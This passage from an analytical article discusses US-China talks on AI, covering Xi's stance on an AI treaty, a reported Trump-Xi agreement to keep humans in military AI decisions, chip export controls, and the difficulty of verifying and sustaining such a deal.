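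Xi's position sounds closer to support for a treaty, but he also gives up less by taking it. China is behind in AI, so almost any slowdown would hurt American companies more. Calling for cooperation does not commit China to opening its chip factories and data centers to foreign inspectors, which would be a better test of its support for a treaty.

Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would be very hard to verify, because an inspector can count chips but has no obvious way to tell whether an officer considered an AI's advice or approved it without thinking.

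In the same interview, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The Commerce Department had tightened the chip controls three days before the leaders met. American policy is therefore to talk to China about accidents while trying to stay ahead of it. A treaty that capped both countries' clusters would require the United States to give up trying to stay ahead.

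Trump's objection to global rules might still leave room for a deal between two countries. Ronald Reagan campaigned against the arms treaty his predecessor had signed and later signed one of his own. But a formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, and a president can abandon a less formal agreement, as Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. Chinese negotiators would have to consider whether later presidents would keep an American promise to limit AI.

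Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne expects tariff cuts and the future of the two countries' trade truce to be on the agenda.
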